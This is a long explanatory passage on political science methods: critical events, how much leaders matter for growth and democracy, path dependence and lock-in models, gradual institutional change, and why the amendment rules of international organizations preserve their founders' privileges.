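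Dunning objects that people reason about the likelihood of past events all the time. Military commanders reviewing a successful mission, for example, want to know whether success was probable or they were lucky. Researchers reason this way too. Dunning counts 13 uses of "likely" and 10 of "more likely" in the Colliers' discussions of how one condition affected another in *Shaping the Political Arena*. The Colliers also write about necessary and sufficient conditions, so their method allowed them to find either probabilistic or deterministic relationships. Researchers can't discover that a particular outcome was inevitable if they assume from the start that all outcomes were.

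Mahoney's two positions are compatible because the earlier one is about what theory leads people to expect and the later one is about what happened. He also allows that someone can estimate the chance of an outcome beforehand, though he regards the estimate as subjective. But that estimate is the quantity of interest to anyone asking what leaders could have done.

Dunning applies the same point to legacies, using an argument by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. Suppose a country must complete three steps to stay on a path, and has a 0.8 probability of completing each one. If the steps are independent, its probability of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With a probability of 0.7 at each step, the result is about 0.34. A path can thus be unlikely to last even when each step is likely to succeed. The calculation does not hold if each step makes the next one more probable,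 as in a self-reinforcing process.

### How García-Montoya and Mahoney combine contingency with importance

Whether an event was contingent or predictable does not determine how large or lasting its effects are. *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2023) therefore defines a critical event as a contingent event that is causally important for an outcome in a specific case.

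*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats contingency as a matter of degree. It proposes imagining the ways a case could have gone, which philosophers call possible worlds, and measuring an event's contingency as the percentage of those worlds in which it does not happen. An event with an 80 per cent probability is therefore 20 per cent contingent. The estimate depends on a theory or other well-specified expectations, so the measure refines Mahoney's earlier criterion, and two researchers with different theories may score the same event differently.

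An event's causal importance depends on how close it came to being necessary for the outcome and how close it came to being sufficient. A researcher judges necessity by looking for the smallest alteration to the event that would remove it but leave the outcome in place. To judge sufficiency, the researcher keeps the event and looks for the smallest change in circumstances that would prevent the outcome. The larger the change required, the higher the event scores on that measure. A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one measure and well above zero on both.

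Châtelet's statement on 4 August, for example, was not very necessary for the nobles' surrender if another noble would have made a similar declaration a few minutes later. To test whether it was sufficient, a researcher could imagine the same statement with Thouret in the chair. If he could have stopped the rush of renunciations by enforcing the rules of debate, the statement was not very sufficient. If the researcher estimates its contingency at 60 per cent, its necessity at 30 per cent and its sufficiency at 75 per cent, the statement counts as a critical event, mainly because it was nearly sufficient under the conditions of that night.

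These numbers are invented, and real ones would also rest on judgement, because nobody can count possible worlds. The method is useful because researchers must estimate separately how surprising an event was and how much depended on it, so critics can dispute one estimate without rejecting the other.

García-Montoya and Mahoney do not expect critical events to explain most outcomes. Many small, unsurprising causes may together produce a puzzling result, and an analyst should test this gradual explanation against the critical event. For 4 August, the obvious gradual explanation is the spirit of reform that had been developing in France for decades, which Elster thinks was a common cause of the grievance lists and the decrees. If that spirit would have ended noble privilege within a few years anyway, Châtelet's statement affected when and how it was abolished far more than whether it was.

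## How much individual leaders change outcomes

Châtelet was one noble among many, and someone else might have spoken in his place. But a president or monarch has powers that nobody else in the country has, so who holds the post could matter a great deal. To find out, researchers ask whether another person in the same position would have acted differently, and whether that would have changed the result.

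### Why loosened constraints should make leaders matter more

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, place Tolstoy and Thomas Carlyle at opposite ends of an old debate. Tolstoy thought that historians attach the names of great men to events that no individual could have influenced, while Carlyle thought that such men largely made history. Max Weber took a position between them, believing that an individual could have a large effect, but only where neither the bureaucracy nor traditional norms stood in the way.

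Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to democracies. Candidates who need a majority have to move towards the voter in the middle, and once in office they need the consent of veto players, the institutions or parties that can block a decision. When these constraints are tight, two leaders with very different beliefs may adopt much the same policy. If the constraints loosen, as they do in a critical juncture, the leaders' differences should start to affect policy.

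But a crisis can also take away a leader's means of acting. A president whose army and civil service are falling apart faces few obstacles but cannot get much done. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders on growth in the poorest countries, and speculate that this may be because their states are weak. In such cases, personal influence may matter more than the powers of the office. *Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025), a study of unions in Myanmar, suggests that leaders may be critical where an organization has no formal way to make people follow. Loosened constraints should therefore make a leader's identity matter most when officials still obey the office, or when the leader can persuade people without it.

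It is hard to tell how much leaders change outcomes by comparing what happened under different leaders, because conditions also affect who leads. According to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, coups are less likely when growth is good, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. A leader who takes over in a slump may get the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

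### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken needed changes of leader that the economy had not caused, so they studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Their data cover 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since economic trouble might have motivated the killers. They had enough growth data for 57 of the remaining 77.

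For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with its average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Losing a good leader should lower growth and losing a bad one should raise it, so they did not expect the changes to go in one direction. The average change across the 57 deaths was close to zero. They tested whether the changes, up or down, were larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce.

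Their statistic, J, is the average squared change in growth divided by the value expected from ordinary fluctuations. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it came to 1.31. From J they estimated how much leaders differ in their effect on growth. If a leader's quality is unrelated to that of the successor, the standard deviation of leaders' effects is

s × √((J − 1) / T)

where s is the standard deviation of annual growth (6 percentage points) and T is the number of years on each side of the death (5). This gives 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation better than average thus adds about 1.5 points to growth each year, which over a decade would leave the economy some 15 per cent larger. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true figure is higher.

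If leaders made no difference, J would be this large about 6 per cent of the time. In a second test, which makes no assumptions about how growth behaves, a result this strong would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Jones and Olken also moved the comparison back by five or six years, to periods when there should have been no effect, and found nothing unusual.

The effect came from autocracies. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats in the sample, which implies a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders, the value expected if leaders made no difference. The effect was especially clear for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect an effect for the 15 whose countries had parties. In Mozambique, output shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalized all private land and set up a one-party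 communist state. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the country's insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent.

These results fit Weber's view, but the groups are small, and twenty-two deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect in democracies. Autocracies also differ from democracies in how people gain and lose power, as Jones and Olken acknowledge, so looser constraints may not fully explain the results.

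*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009), a later study by the same economists, concerns institutions directly. It compares what followed successful assassinations of leaders with what followed failed attempts, because attempts are rarely random but their success often depends on luck. It finds that countries were more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an autocrat survived an attempt. One person's survival can therefore hold back a change of regime. It is less clear that the autocrat's own decisions made the difference, because the sudden death of any ruler may give opponents an opening. The assassination may itself be what Soifer calls the permissive condition.

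### Separating leaders from luck

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that can include all leaders, however they left office. A common way to measure leaders' effects is to calculate r², here the share of the variation in an outcome that lines up with who was in charge. But r² can be high even if leaders do nothing, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and whoever is in office during a run appears to have caused it. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors at random, the mayors still seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment.

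To get a benchmark, they shuffle the order in which a country's leaders served, keeping each leader's term in one piece and at its real length, and calculate r² again. Many repetitions show how high r² would be by luck alone, since the shuffled data contain the same runs of good and bad years and the same number of leaders. If the real order fits better than nearly all the shuffled ones, growth tended to change when the leader did.

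Suppose a country's economy grows by 4, 4 and 1 per cent in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Growth is constant within each term, so r² is 1. If B had served first, A's term would have included growth of 4 and 1 per cent, and r² would be only 0.25. The real order fits better, but with only two possible orders, it would do so half the time by chance. The test therefore needs many leaders who served for different lengths of time.

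Using growth data from 1876 to 2010, Berry and Fowler found an r² of 0.275 with world leaders in their real order and an average of 0.244 when they shuffled the order. Only three of 1,000 shuffles produced a higher r² than the real order. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, almost the same as Jones and Olken's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. An unexpected death may disrupt an economy whoever the leader was, which would inflate Jones and Olken's estimate. To guard against this, Jones and Olken also ran their tests without the first year or two after the death. The results for autocrats held up well, but when they skipped two years, one of the two tests no longer showed a significant effect for leaders as a whole.

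Berry and Fowler also report that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, but this is not a share of variance in the usual sense. If leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and annual growth has one of 6, leaders account for (1.5 / 6)², or about 6 per cent, of the variance. A good leader can do a lot for an economy over ten years, but most of the variation in annual growth has other causes.

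Their results also qualify the contrast between autocracies and democracies, because leader effects were not confined to stable autocracies. They found some evidence of leader effects in the 29 countries that were autocracies throughout, and little in the 35 that were always democracies. The strongest evidence came from the 89 countries that changed from one to the other at least once. The test includes these countries' decades without a regime change, so it cannot show whether leaders matter most during transitions.

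Leaders who affect one outcome may not affect others. Berry and Fowler found that American governors influenced state revenue, federal aid and property crime but not income or employment, and they detected no effect of mayors on any of the six outcomes they examined. Jones and Olken likewise found that inflation changed after autocrats died but saw no unusual change in armed conflict, though wars may be too rare for their sample to reveal one. Smith and Gray have since extended Berry and Fowler's test to pre-modern settings in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*.

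All these tests are about whether leaders matter in general. Judging a particular leader is much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of individual national leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to have made a significant contribution than leaders of democracies. Average growth during a leader's time in office, the figure people usually cite, was almost useless for estimating that leader's contribution. Berry and Fowler found that even the best records over an American football coach's first four seasons could have been luck, although coaches' results are far easier to measure than those of national leaders.

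### Presidents, kings and party leaders in interwar Europe

A politician who faces one great crisis leaves little data, so the evidence about any one decision has to come from case studies. In his 2001 article *Defending Democracy*, Capoccia compared European democracies that faced strong extremist parties between the wars, which he defined as parties opposed to pluralist democracy or to the unity of the state. At their peak, such parties held about a third of the seats in the lower house in Finland and Czechoslovakia, and almost a quarter in Belgium. All three democracies survived these challenges, while those of Italy and Germany collapsed.

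Capoccia's explanation centres on what he calls border parties, the moderate parties closest to the extremists. Border parties lose voters to the extremists and are tempted to win them back by moving towards the extremists' positions or allying with them. But when extremists hold many seats, the government usually needs the border parties for its majority. It is stable enough to act against the extremists if the border parties stay loyal, but may be unable to act at all if they defect. The head of state can influence both the parties' bargaining and the government's response.

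In Italy, many Liberals and Conservatives allied themselves with the Fascists in 1921, and King Victor Emmanuel III decided not to oppose the Fascist insurrection of 1922. In Germany, the National Conservatives moved to the extreme after 1928. The centre parties broke with the Social Democrats in 1930 and then relied on President Hindenburg to govern by decree. By late 1932 the democratic parties no longer had enough seats to form a majority. In both countries the conservatives who wanted to work with the extremists wrongly believed they would be the senior partner.

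In 1936, Belgium's Rexist party, an authoritarian movement that had broken away from the Catholic Party, won about 11 per cent of the seats a few months after its foundation. Part of the Catholic Party wanted to join it in a "bloc of order", but the leadership kept to an alliance with the Liberals and Socialists. The three parties struggled to form a coalition, and the country went a month without a government amid large strikes. King Leopold III then summoned the leaders of the parties' factions and asked them to agree. A government took office two days later. It banned a Rexist mass demonstration and kept the party's leader, Léon Degrelle, off state radio. When Degrelle engineered a by-election in April 1937 as a challenge to the regime, he lost.

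In Finland, the danger came from the Lapua Movement, a violent right-wing organization that had forced parliament to pass sweeping laws against the Communists. President Svinhufvud used the emergency powers in those laws to stop an armed Lapua uprising in early 1932, then outlawed the movement. The chief of staff supported him despite strong pressure from within the army. By then most of the moderate parties, including the Agrarians, had turned away from Lapua, so the movement was isolated when the president acted.

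In Czechoslovakia, the main threat to democracy was a party of the German minority that acted as an ally of Nazi Germany. President Masaryk could have banned it before the 1935 election but chose not to, partly because he expected parliament to moderate it. It won about two thirds of the Sudeten German vote. Capoccia calls the decision a gross miscalculation, but Masaryk had few good alternatives because insisting on a ban would have endangered the governing coalition. Right-wing leaders of the Agrarian Party, the largest in the country, had hoped to use the German party to build a majority without the Social Democrats. Masaryk and Edvard Beneš, who succeeded him as president, defeated this plan by allying with Milan Hodža, the leader of the Agrarians' Slovak wing. The government then passed a far-reaching emergency law while making concessions to the German minority. Democracy held until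 foreign powers began dismembering the country in 1938.

Legal powers alone cannot explain the different outcomes, since Weimar Germany also had special laws against extremists. The cases give better evidence that party leaders mattered than that heads of state did. In every democracy that survived, both the president or king and the decisive moderate parties resisted the extremists, while in Italy and Germany neither did. Because the two causes were present or absent together in all five cases, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Czechoslovakia is the most informative case, because its president made a serious mistake and democracy still survived while enough of the Agrarians stayed with the coalition.

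### Whether conditions choose the leaders

A sceptic can object that a society's conditions determine which leaders it gets. On this view, countries with strong support for democracy chose presidents who would defend it, while Germany, where support was weaker, elected Hindenburg. Differences between the countries would then explain both their choice of leaders and the outcomes.

The two kings do not fit this argument well. Victor Emmanuel gave way to the extremists, while Leopold helped to keep them out. Both inherited their thrones, and neither the voters nor the parties of the day had chosen them, so the difference between the two men cannot simply reflect whom their countries preferred in the crisis. Their situations did differ in other respects, however, and Leopold had party leaders who were willing to listen.

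Capoccia has a more general reply. If social conditions decided whether a democracy survived, action against extremists would work only where the extremists were weak and the action was unnecessary. Yet Finland, Czechoslovakia and Belgium acted against strong extremists and succeeded. A structuralist could answer that social conditions in these countries must have been better than they looked, and that Germany's extremists grew stronger than theirs ever did. But the first answer is circular because it infers the conditions from the outcome, just as it is circular to infer a critical juncture from the change that followed.

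The studies of economic growth offer firmer evidence because they deal with two forms of selection separately. One is that conditions may determine when a leader leaves. Studying leaders who died of illness largely avoids this problem. To gauge its effect on their own test, Berry and Fowler first estimated that a year of growth one standard deviation above normal reduced a leader's chance of losing office the following year by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent. When they simulated that much selection with no true leader effects, the test gave a false positive 5.5 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent.

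Conditions may also determine what kind of person takes over. If they always produced the same kind of leader, successors would resemble their predecessors and growth would not change after a leader's death. Growth did change, so conditions cannot determine the choice of leader that closely, at least in autocracies. A sceptic could reasonably reply that conditions in China when Mao died in 1976 were very different from those that had brought him to power in 1949, so his death may have allowed a change for which pressure had been building for years. Growth rose from an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao to 5.9 per cent afterwards. But even on that account Mao mattered, because he had been holding the change back.

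The way leaders are selected can also hide how much leadership matters. Berry and Fowler point out that if democratic elections reliably produce competent leaders, those leaders will differ little and comparing them will show no effect, even though putting a random citizen in charge might be disastrous. So the weak results for democracies do not show that their leaders are powerless.

### Leaders who found institutions

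None of this measures the influence of people who create institutions. Berry and Fowler assume that leaders affect growth only while they are in office, and Jones and Olken look for changes after a leader dies. A founder's most important effect may be a set of rules that outlasts them. If growth continued unchanged under those rules, it would be treated as evidence in both methods that the founder made no difference.

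Two of the deaths in Jones and Olken's data illustrate the problem. In Mozambique, Machel's one-party state gave way to multi-party politics under his successor, so the change in growth after his death captures much of the effect of what he had built. Growth also turned around sharply in Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini died in 1989, which may partly reflect how he conducted the war with Iraq. But the Islamic Republic he founded outlived him, so comparing growth before and after his death cannot measure the effect of founding it.

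Founders also seldom act alone. In a constituent assembly, the result may depend on who moves first, as Ermakoff argues for 4 August 1789, and that person need not hold high office. An international settlement needs the consent of several governments. German unification, for example, needed the consent of Kohl, Bush and Gorbachev. Even if we knew exactly what one of them contributed, we would not know whether the other two would have accepted a different agreement.

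## How a choice becomes hard to reverse

A founder's rules outlast the founder only if later leaders cannot easily change them or see no reason to. To explain how an early choice comes to last, social scientists often start with a simple probability model, an urn of coloured balls.

### Pólya's urn

In George Pólya's urn model, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Pólya introduced the model to represent, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007).

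Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens a quarter of the time (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). The urn now holds four red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 0.8. A red draw would raise the red share to 5/6, and a blue one would lower it to 4/6. The expected share after the draw is still 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8. The same holds for every later draw, so the expected long-run share is also 0.8.

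The long-run share may be quite different. In the theorem that Pemantle gives, the share always settles at a level that depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first three draws are red, the probability that the red share settles below x is x⁴. Red then has a 1 in 16 chance of ending in the minority and only about a 4 per cent chance of ending above 99 per cent, and neither colour ever takes over completely.

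The share settles because each new ball has less effect on it than the one before. When the urn holds five balls, a blue draw lowers the red share from 0.80 to 0.67. When it holds 1,000 balls, 800 of them red, a blue draw lowers the share only to 0.799.

Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the order of events does not matter in the urn model, although political scientists often use the model to show that it does. Drawing three reds and then a blue leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing a blue and then three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. A historian who thinks an event was decisive because it came first needs a different model.

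### When one option takes over

All the drivers on Arthur's imagined island end up on one side of the road, unlike in Pólya's urn, where both colours survive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how one option can take over completely, using two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment.

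Puffert's encyclopaedia article *Path Dependence* gives an example in which people choose between two technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, some people would get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the others would get 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs the 2-point preference for B, so every later adopter chooses A.

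An option wins once it is 21 adoptions ahead. Until then, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One option is certain to win eventually, and this takes 441 adoptions (21²) on average if people who are indifferent follow their natural preference. If A is 10 ahead, it has a 74 per cent chance of winning.

In the model, reversal also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 for each new adopter of B would win back the people who naturally prefer B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 8.

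Whether one option takes over depends on how strongly past choices affect the next one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the argument, Arthur (1983) noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption run out. One colour can take over an urn if the reinforcement is stronger. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour, then after three reds the next draw is red with probability 16/17 instead of 4/5. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives a general condition under which every draw after some point produces the same colour, and this rule meets it. A claim that politics has "locked in" an institution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the alternatives disappear or only remain small.

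### Why institutions are hard to leave

Arthur identified four features of a technology and its users that produce increasing returns. The economist Douglass North argued that institutions share these features. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) later applied Arthur's reasoning to politics.

Set-up costs are one reason a choice becomes hard to reverse. A new party must pay for offices and organizers before it wins any seats, while an established rival has already paid for its own. Learning is another reason, because officials and lawyers become skilled at using the existing rules and would lose part of that advantage under new ones.

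Coordination effects, which keep drivers on the same side of the road, also apply to the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces it to George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Most engineers later favoured a broader gauge, and none of the original equipment is still in use. But the gauge survived because new lines needed to connect with old ones and railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once.

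The last feature on Arthur's list is adaptive expectations. Voters and donors may avoid a party they expect to lose, which makes its defeat more likely.

Pierson adds a source of persistence that Arthur's model lacks. People with political authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which gives them more authority. A party with a narrow majority might redraw electoral districts and win the next election more easily. After enough such victories the losing side may stop resisting, so the absence of open conflict does not show that people are content. Persistence based on power also differs from coordination because some people would lose from a change. Drivers would all gain from switching sides of the road together if the other side were better, but those who benefit from an unfair electoral map will fight to keep it.

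Pierson argues that reversal is usually harder in politics than in markets, for several reasons. Citizens cannot switch to a rival constitution the way dissatisfied customers can switch to another seller. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, and Stockman replied that he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The people who design institutions also often make them difficult to amend, because they expect their opponents to hold office one day.

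The pension overhaul that George W. Bush failed to get through Congress shows how switching costs build up. Social Security uses today's contributions to pay today's pensioners. If workers put part of their contributions into private accounts instead, the government has to find other money to pay people who have already retired. That problem did not exist when the programme began, because nobody had yet earned a pension.

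Governments do have one advantage over markets, because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson cites Britain's adoption of metric units, but considers it a modest example because the main difficulty was coordination and the other costs were fairly low.

He cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations as evidence that organizations persist. Skocpol found 58 that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or 0.5 per cent for associations open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. This persistence is impressive, but it does not show that increasing returns were responsible. The original cause may still have been operating, as with the Colliers' isolated miners, if Americans went on wanting what these associations offered.

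Page disputes the link between increasing returns and path dependence more generally. An early choice can also last because it shuts out alternatives. Page's example comes from Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. Franklin Roosevelt secured public pensions in the 1930s but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls prevented employers from raising pay, so they competed for workers by offering health benefits. The health system that developed catered to firms, which made individual plans less workable. In this account, employers' plans lasted both because their advantages grew and because other kinds of insurance faced obstacles.

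### Reactive sequences

In the processes described so far, each step encourages another in the same direction. Mahoney calls this a self-reinforcing sequence. He distinguishes it from a reactive sequence, in which each event responds to the one before and may push in the opposite direction. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes him as defining a reactive sequence as a chain of "temporally ordered and causally connected" events.

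The Colliers' Latin American cases include both reactive and self-reinforcing sequences. The swing from reform to authoritarian reaction and back to the centre was reactive. The ties between unions and parties could reinforce themselves, because a union that had invested in a party had reason to stay with it.

To show that a sequence is self-reinforcing, a researcher needs evidence that leaving the chosen path became harder over time, whereas a reactive sequence requires evidence that each event provoked the next. The final outcome of a reactive sequence may be one that the people who made the first choice were trying to prevent. Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes because he thinks that using it for both has made the concept vague, though he does not deny that reactions matter.

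### What the QWERTY dispute was about

An arrangement can persist without being worse than the alternatives. Economists have argued over this mainly using the example of the QWERTY keyboard.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were building typewriters that did not jam in this way. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and instructors taught it on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that employers had. Typists were expensive to retrain, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so between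 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

David concluded that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. In those experiments, retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert reports that they showed the experiments behind the most dramatic claims to be dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. With a 5 per cent advantage, someone who spent 100 hours retraining would have to type for 2,000 hours to get the time back.

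This greatly weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it does much less damage to David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. They also inferred from the fierce competition among manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout. That is possible, but manufacturers would have behaved the same way if QWERTY's only advantage had been the number of people who already knew it.

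In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis went on to question whether markets get stuck with inferior products at all. They criticized a second version of Arthur's model, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A has a payoff of 10 at first, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer chooses A, and after 90 adoptions its payoff is 19, although B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen B instead. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. This works only if somebody foresees how much B will improve, and Puffert argues that in the cases usually cited nobody could.

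Their remedy is even less likely to work for political institutions. Pierson points out that nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to build one. People also disagree about what counts as an improvement, because rules that harm one group may benefit another. Evidence that an institution survives because of its history therefore doesn't show that it is a bad one, and we can't conclude that people chose an institution because it works well.

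### The case for gradual change

These arguments help explain why institutions stay the same, but many institutions change profoundly without a crisis. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen objected that scholars tended to associate small changes with stability and transformation with sudden breakdown, which left out small changes that add up to a transformation. Their main example was the liberalization of rich economies from the 1980s onwards, which happened largely without the kind of collapse that critical juncture theory would lead scholars to look for.

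Mahoney had written about path dependence a decade before he and Thelen published *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In it, they argue that rules always favour some people over others, so the losers have a standing motive to change them. Rules are also ambiguous, so whoever enforces them can shift their meaning. An institution therefore needs continual political support to stay as it is. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four forms of change, including the layering and drift that can slowly alter a public pension scheme.

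American health insurance changed by layering in 1965, when Congress created Medicare, a public programme for people aged 65 and over, and left employers' health plans in place.

The federal minimum wage is an example of drift. It rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for at least fifteen years while consumer prices rose by more than 40 per cent. Inflation took away a large part of minimum-wage workers' protection without any vote to reduce it.

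Conversion means putting existing rules to a new use. Thelen's main example is an 1897 German law that gave artisans' organizations authority over apprenticeships. The government hoped to strengthen small producers as a conservative counterweight to the labour movement. Over the next century the training system spread through industry, and trade unions came to help run it.

Displacement occurs when new rules replace old ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow. Britain officially began changing to metric units in 1965, industry by industry, and its road signs still give distances in miles.

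Mahoney and Thelen argue that the form of change depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block reform and how much freedom people have in applying the rules.

| | Little freedom in applying the rules | Much freedom in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block reform** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot easily block reform** | Displacement | Conversion |

The scheme is useful, but some cases do not fit it. It associates drift with rules that leave room for interpretation, yet the minimum wage is a clear case of drift even though a rate of $7.25 leaves almost none. It drifted because the law set the rate as a fixed dollar amount and opponents could block an increase.

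### How much of the contrast survives

Defenders of path dependence can reply that some gradual change is a sign of lock-in. Reformers often add a layer because they cannot remove what is underneath, and drift occurs when the same obstacles prevent anyone from updating a rule. Pierson also does not claim that institutions stand still. He quotes Margaret Levi's comparison of history to a tree, in which a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one she started on. Increasing returns make some changes much harder than others, so reformers are likely to try the easier ones.

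This reply is reasonable, but if every change short of abolition counts as staying on the path, almost no evidence could count against the theory. In the case of German apprenticeship, one scholar could report a century of continuity because young people still learned trades largely by working in firms, while another could report a reversal because a system meant to contain organized labour ended up giving it influence. Both would be right because they would be describing different outcomes. Researchers therefore need to name the outcome in advance, as Capoccia and Kelemen require for identifying a juncture.

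Critical junctures and gradual change can also shape the same institution, as with Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome. The negotiations explain why judges had the procedure it created, but not most of what judges and litigants later did with it.

Choices made during a crisis and later reinterpretation are sometimes competing explanations. Suppose two countries adopt different labour laws during a crisis, and over the next twenty years courts and employers reinterpret the laws until they work in the same way. The crisis then has no lasting effect on how the laws work. If the two countries instead adopt identical laws, and reinterpretation makes them work differently, the crisis cannot explain the difference.

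Institutions are therefore not simply fluid for a moment and then frozen. It still seems right that replacing an institution can be far harder after people have adapted to it than before, as the subsidy in Arthur's model illustrates. How long this difficulty lasts depends on what keeps the institution in place. Belgium and the Netherlands kept driving on the right after Napoleon fell because every driver still needed to do what the others did. Machel's one-party state in Mozambique depended much more on who held power, and his successor gave it up.

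## Why founding designs of international organizations last

The founding design of an international organization consists of its founders' choices about who may join, how members vote, what the organization does and how members can amend these rules. The amendment rule strongly affects how long the rest will last. If it gives the founders a veto, they can block any attempt to remove their privileges, even long after the balance of power behind those privileges has shifted.

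### Building an order after a major war

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war is unusually powerful, and much of the old order has collapsed. In Soifer's terms, the collapse is a permissive condition, and what the winner does next is part of the productive condition. The winner can dominate the weaker states, leave them to their own disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order.

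A lasting order needs the cooperation of weaker states, which have reason to fear both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry argues that the winner can reassure them by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power, which he calls "strategic restraint". The weaker states gain some protection and a say in decisions. The winner gives up some immediate gains but expects the rules to keep favouring it after its lead has shrunk, so it has a motive to make them hard to change. Talbert (2019), reviewing *After Victory*, summarizes the finding as the paradox that winners did best when they accepted limits on their own power.

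The record of foundings and closures supports the idea that wars remove old organizations and make room for new ones. About 29 per cent of the world's intergovernmental organizations ceased to exist in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s, and governments created many new ones soon after each world war.

However, the victors of 1945 made some of their most important choices before they won. Delegates designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at Bretton Woods in July 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, when the United States still wanted Soviet help against Japan. The designs therefore reflect what the allies needed from one another during the war. The restraint they accepted also had limits, because each great power can veto any order the Council might give it.

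Alex Roland's review of the book (2003) describes Ikenberry as optimistic that the United States had found a workable formula for order and used it to build "stickier institutions". The institutions have lasted, but the voluntary cooperation Ikenberry emphasizes is only one possible reason. The amendment rules would have protected much of the founders' position even without that cooperation.

| Rules to be changed | Agreement required | Who can block a change alone |
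|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter | Two thirds of members must adopt the amendment and two thirds must ratify it (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States |
| IMF Articles of Agreement | In general, three fifths of members, holding 85 per cent of the votes | The United States, with about 16.5 per cent |
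| IMF quotas | 85 per cent of the votes, and the consent of each member whose quota changes | The United States, and any member in the case of its own quota |
| World Health Organization (WHO) Constitution | Two thirds of the Health Assembly must adopt the amendment and two thirds of members must accept it | Nobody |

### The Security Council veto

The UN Charter of 1945 created a Security Council of eleven members. Five were permanent (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elected the other six for two-year terms. Non-procedural decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members.

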